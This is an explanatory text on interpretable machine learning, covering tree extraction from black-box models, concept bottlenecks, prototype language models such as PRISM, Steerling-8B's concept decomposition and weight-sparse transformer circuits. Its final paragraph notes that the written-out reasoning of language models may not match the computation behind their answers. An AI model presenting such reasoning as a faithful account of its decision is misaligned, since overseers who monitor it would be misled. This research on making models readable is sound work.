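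Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies even if a loan officer made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR may not. It too requires an explanation and leaves the choice of model to the lender. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027.

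## Neural networks and language models built to be read

A small decision tree is little use for images and text, which reach a model as pixels and fragments of words. Some researchers train a tree to imitate a neural network. Others redesign the network so that people can recognise what some of its parts stand for.

### Trees that imitate a black box

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows, because each question splits the cases into smaller groups. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoided this problem when they grew trees to copy a black box. Their diabetes data covered only 404 training patients, but a black box can label any number of invented patients.

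1. Fit a probability distribution to the training data, so that a program can generate similar cases.
2. Start with a tree that has one leaf.
3. For each leaf, generate new cases that meet every condition on the path to it, and run the black box on them.
4. Find the question that most reduces the Gini impurity of the black box's outputs.
5. Split the leaf where this reduction is largest, and repeat until the tree reaches its size limit.

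An older method generated cases from the whole distribution and discarded those that didn't reach the leaf. If one case in 1,000 reaches it, that method needs about a million to get 1,000 useful ones. Bastani and colleagues generate those 1,000 directly. They prove that, with enough samples, their tree approaches the one that greedy growth would produce from unlimited data. But a tree of that size may still be too simple to match the black box.

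They measured fidelity on held-out cases, usually with the F1 score instead of the share of matching outputs. Their trees did better than ordinary CART trees on every problem, though often only slightly.

| Black box | Extracted tree | CART tree |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Neural network, skin disease | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Random forest, prostate cancer | 0.900 | 0.818 |
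| Neural network, prostate cancer | 0.842 | 0.820 |

In a simulated driving problem, the extracted tree's action matched the black box's only 81.3% of the time. None of the tests used images or text.

Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about two imitations of a random forest that predicted diabetes, a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter rule list. The students were significantly more accurate with the tree. To answer one question about the rule list, they had to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered correctly. On the matching question about the tree, 91% did. People without this training might do worse with both.

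The tree also exposed a fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a low risk of diabetes for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical link, but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in that group with no previous visits had a higher risk than patients with one. This resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, except that here people found it by explaining a black box. The forest was a weak predictor of real outcomes, with an F1 score of 0.24.

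A tree extracted from a forest looks just like a tree that is interpretable by design. But if a hospital still makes its decisions with the forest, the tree is only a post-hoc explanation, and it will mislead doctors whenever the two models disagree.

Bastani and colleagues write that a tree that approximates a black box closely enough mirrors its computation, but their fidelity scores measure only whether the outputs agree. The tree can also change from one extraction to the next. Even with 20,000 samples, two trees extracted for the diabetes problem had the same question in the same place only 67% of the time on average, so the explanation a doctor got would depend partly on which run she saw.

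Using this approach on photographs requires first replacing the pixels with features that people understand. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, trained simple classifiers to detect labelled concepts, such as "wheel" or "sky", from the activity inside an image network. They discarded classifiers less than 75% accurate and grew a tree on the outputs of the rest. For photographs of flowers, dogs, cars and people, a tree of depth five matched the network's classification about 91% of the time. The tree classified an image with a wheel as a car, and one with an eyebrow but no wheel as a person.

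Telling four very different classes apart is an easy test. A classifier can also detect information in a network that the network doesn't use. For example, it may detect from the network's activity that a picture contains a wheel, even if the network recognises cars by the road beneath them.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck closes that gap by making the concepts part of the prediction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. One part of the network converts the input into scores for named concepts, and a second, simple part uses only those scores to make the prediction:

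input → concept scores → prediction

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint", and a weighted sum of their scores might predict how severe the patient's arthritis is. A doctor who sees no bone spurs can set that score to zero and get a new prediction. A small decision tree could also take the place of the weighted sum. To train the network, people have to label each training image with the right concepts as well as the right prediction.

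The main criticism is that concept scores can leak information that their labels don't describe. Suppose the network gives a bone-spur score of 0.81 to X-rays from one hospital and 0.83 to similar ones from another. A doctor would read both as "bone spurs present", but the second part of the network could use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. If one hospital has sicker patients, this would improve the predictions, so training might encourage it. The doctor would see the correct score and weight, but the label wouldn't show that the score also encodes the hospital.

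One remedy is to train the second part on the true concept labels instead of the network's scores, so that it can't learn to use such differences. But then the prediction can use only what the listed concepts convey, and nobody can list everything that matters in a photograph or a page of text. Some later designs therefore add unlabelled concepts to capture information the list misses.

### Comparing an input with stored examples

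A prototype network explains a prediction by showing similar cases. In the version for images, training produces a set of prototypes, each matched to a real training example. The network measures how similar a new image is to each prototype and adds up the evidence for each class. The explanation for identifying a bird might be that its head resembles the head in a stored photograph. Lipton's explanations by example also show similar cases, but in a prototype network the comparison with those cases produces the prediction.

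The network calculates this similarity from its internal numbers, so it may not match the similarity people see. Two photographs of birds' heads might look alike to a person because of the beaks, while the network scores them as similar because both have a blurred green background. The photographs alone don't show which feature the network used.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, adapted the idea to text with a design called PRISM. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Just before this step, it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state. PRISM compares the hidden state with a bank of prototypes and keeps only the few that are most similar. The score of a candidate token is then

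score = remainder + a₁·s₁ + a₂·s₂ + …

where a₁ is the similarity to the first active prototype and s₁ is the fixed amount by which that prototype favours the token. The remainder carries whatever the prototypes leave out. When it is large, the readable part of the sum says little about the prediction.

A PRISM prototype is the centre of a cluster of similar contexts rather than one stored example, because the same context can lead to many different next words. Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. On average, these were either more accurate than matching ordinary models or at most 2.5 percentage points less accurate. People can switch off a prototype to suppress unwanted text without retraining the model.

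Nearly every prototype was very close to some real piece of text, with average similarities of about 0.94 to 1. But those figures use the model's own measure of similarity, so the objection that people might judge similarity differently remains. Another language model wrote the prototypes' names, which Ley and colleagues treat as convenient summaries.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

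The largest of these systems is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Most language models write one token after another, but Steerling fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, in any order. Training it to do this also prepares it to handle blanks, so people can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank.

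Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and a program grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tones of voice. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text with them. Steerling also learns about 100,000 unlabelled concepts for itself. Just before it chooses a token, it splits its hidden state into three parts, so that each candidate's score is an exact sum:

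score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Suppose the candidate is "loan". Labelled concepts such as "banking" might contribute 2.7 points, unlabelled ones 1.1 and the remainder 0.3, for a total of 4.1. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one token.

The Guide Labs team calls a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

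- the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output,
- the explanation predicts, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes a concept or removes a word,
- training has prepared the model for such changes,
- each concept's description is accurate, and
- the concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the rest reported openly.

This definition is more demanding than most because it covers both the calculation and the words that describe it. The exact sum guarantees the first condition, but the fourth needs evidence from people. Whoever applies the definition chooses the margin and the share, so a developer could set a very low share and still qualify. The team adds that meeting the conditions doesn't make the whole model understandable to people.

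### Testing the concepts

To test the descriptions, nine people looked at lists of words typical of passages with a given label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, called 27% borderline and rejected 17% as incoherent. In a blind comparison of labels for 34 concepts, people rated the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 on average for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people.

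These results support the list of concepts, but they don't show what Steerling's internal concepts encode. To check that, the team took the tokens that each concept promoted most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's label. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. But a leaky concept could also score well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The tokens it promotes most might still all be about sport.

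The team also reports that the concepts account for about 88% of the prediction. That figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, but only the labelled ones can explain the prediction in words. If labelled concepts contributed 0.5 points to a token's score, unlabelled ones 3.1 and the remainder 0.5, all the concepts together would account for 88% of the total, but the labelled ones for only 12%.

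If a concept controls part of the output, turning it up should produce more text about it. After the main phase of training, this worked poorly for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The team traced this to the absence of such changes in training, and added short training phases that included them. A language model rated the text on a scale from 0 to 2. After the extra training, its ratings of how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and its ratings of the writing rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Naming the concept in the prompt, which the team tested before the extra training, scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for the writing, about as good as the improved controls on the team's combined measure.

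### What the concepts cost in performance

The team trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing. It reports that the layer changed the relationship between computing and performance by a small, fixed amount, and that four measures of interpretability improved as models grew. Training directly rewarded three of the four, so some improvement was to be expected. One of them, the separation between labelled and unlabelled concepts, worsened late in Steerling's main training and again when the team taught the model to follow instructions.

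The next table gives average scores on public tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Base version | Version that follows instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

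Steerling's base version scores about 11% below the average of the other six models. Its instruction-following version, the form most people would use, scores about 26% below the average of its five rivals. The other models had between two and 16 times as much computing for training, which probably explains some of the gap. The table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to computing and how much is due to the concepts.

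In a smaller experiment, the team trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, with and without the remainder. Without it, every prediction had to pass through the concepts, and accuracy on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages fell from about 36% to 31%. The team kept the remainder. At least in this design, then, some of the model's performance depends on information that no concept captures.

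The comparison also provides little evidence about the strongest language models of 2026, which are far more capable than any model in the table. The team thinks an interpretable model at that level is feasible but hasn't built one. Guide Labs offers Steerling as a product, and two of the four PRISM researchers also work there, so tests by outsiders would be valuable.

### Removing most of the connections

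PRISM and Steerling make the last step of a language model readable and leave the earlier layers unchanged. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify those layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models with nearly all the connection weights fixed at zero, so that each unit was linked to only a few others. They then removed every part of the model that a given task didn't require and studied the circuit that remained.

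One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, some units detect a quotation mark and record whether it is single or double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. A person can follow every step, much like a path through a decision tree.

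Removing more connections made the circuits simpler but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Steerling has eight billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also chose simple tasks, and finding a small circuit for closing quotation marks doesn't show that one exists for summarising a contract.

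### How much a person can follow

Lipton's tests of simulatability and decomposability give different results for these systems.

| System | Can a person work through it? | Do its parts have a clear meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Small tree extracted from a black box | Yes, but another model makes the predictions | Yes, if the features do |
| Concept bottleneck | Only the step after the concepts | The concepts, unless information leaks |
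| PRISM | Only the final sum | The prototypes, approximately |
| Steerling-8B | Only the final sum | Many labelled concepts |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Circuits for simple tasks | Many parts of those circuits |

None of the large networks is simulatable as a whole. Someone could add up 160 contributions to one of Steerling's tokens, but a transformer with billions of parameters computes how active each concept is. The main difference from the loan tree is that the inputs to a concept model's readable part are themselves predictions by a black box. A refused loan applicant can check from her own records whether she missed a payment. A doctor can see from the X-ray that the score for bone spurs is wrong, but not why the network got it wrong.

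These designs still offer more than an explanation added later, because the concepts or prototypes contribute to the output and people can change them. Building them in from the start also seems to help. Ley and colleagues could attach prototypes to a finished language model, but the prototypes were clearer when they trained the model and prototypes together.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text and may find a mistake or a bad assumption in it, but the text need not describe the computation that produced the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites several studies in which the text did not match the computation, and notes that ordinary training does nothing to make them match.
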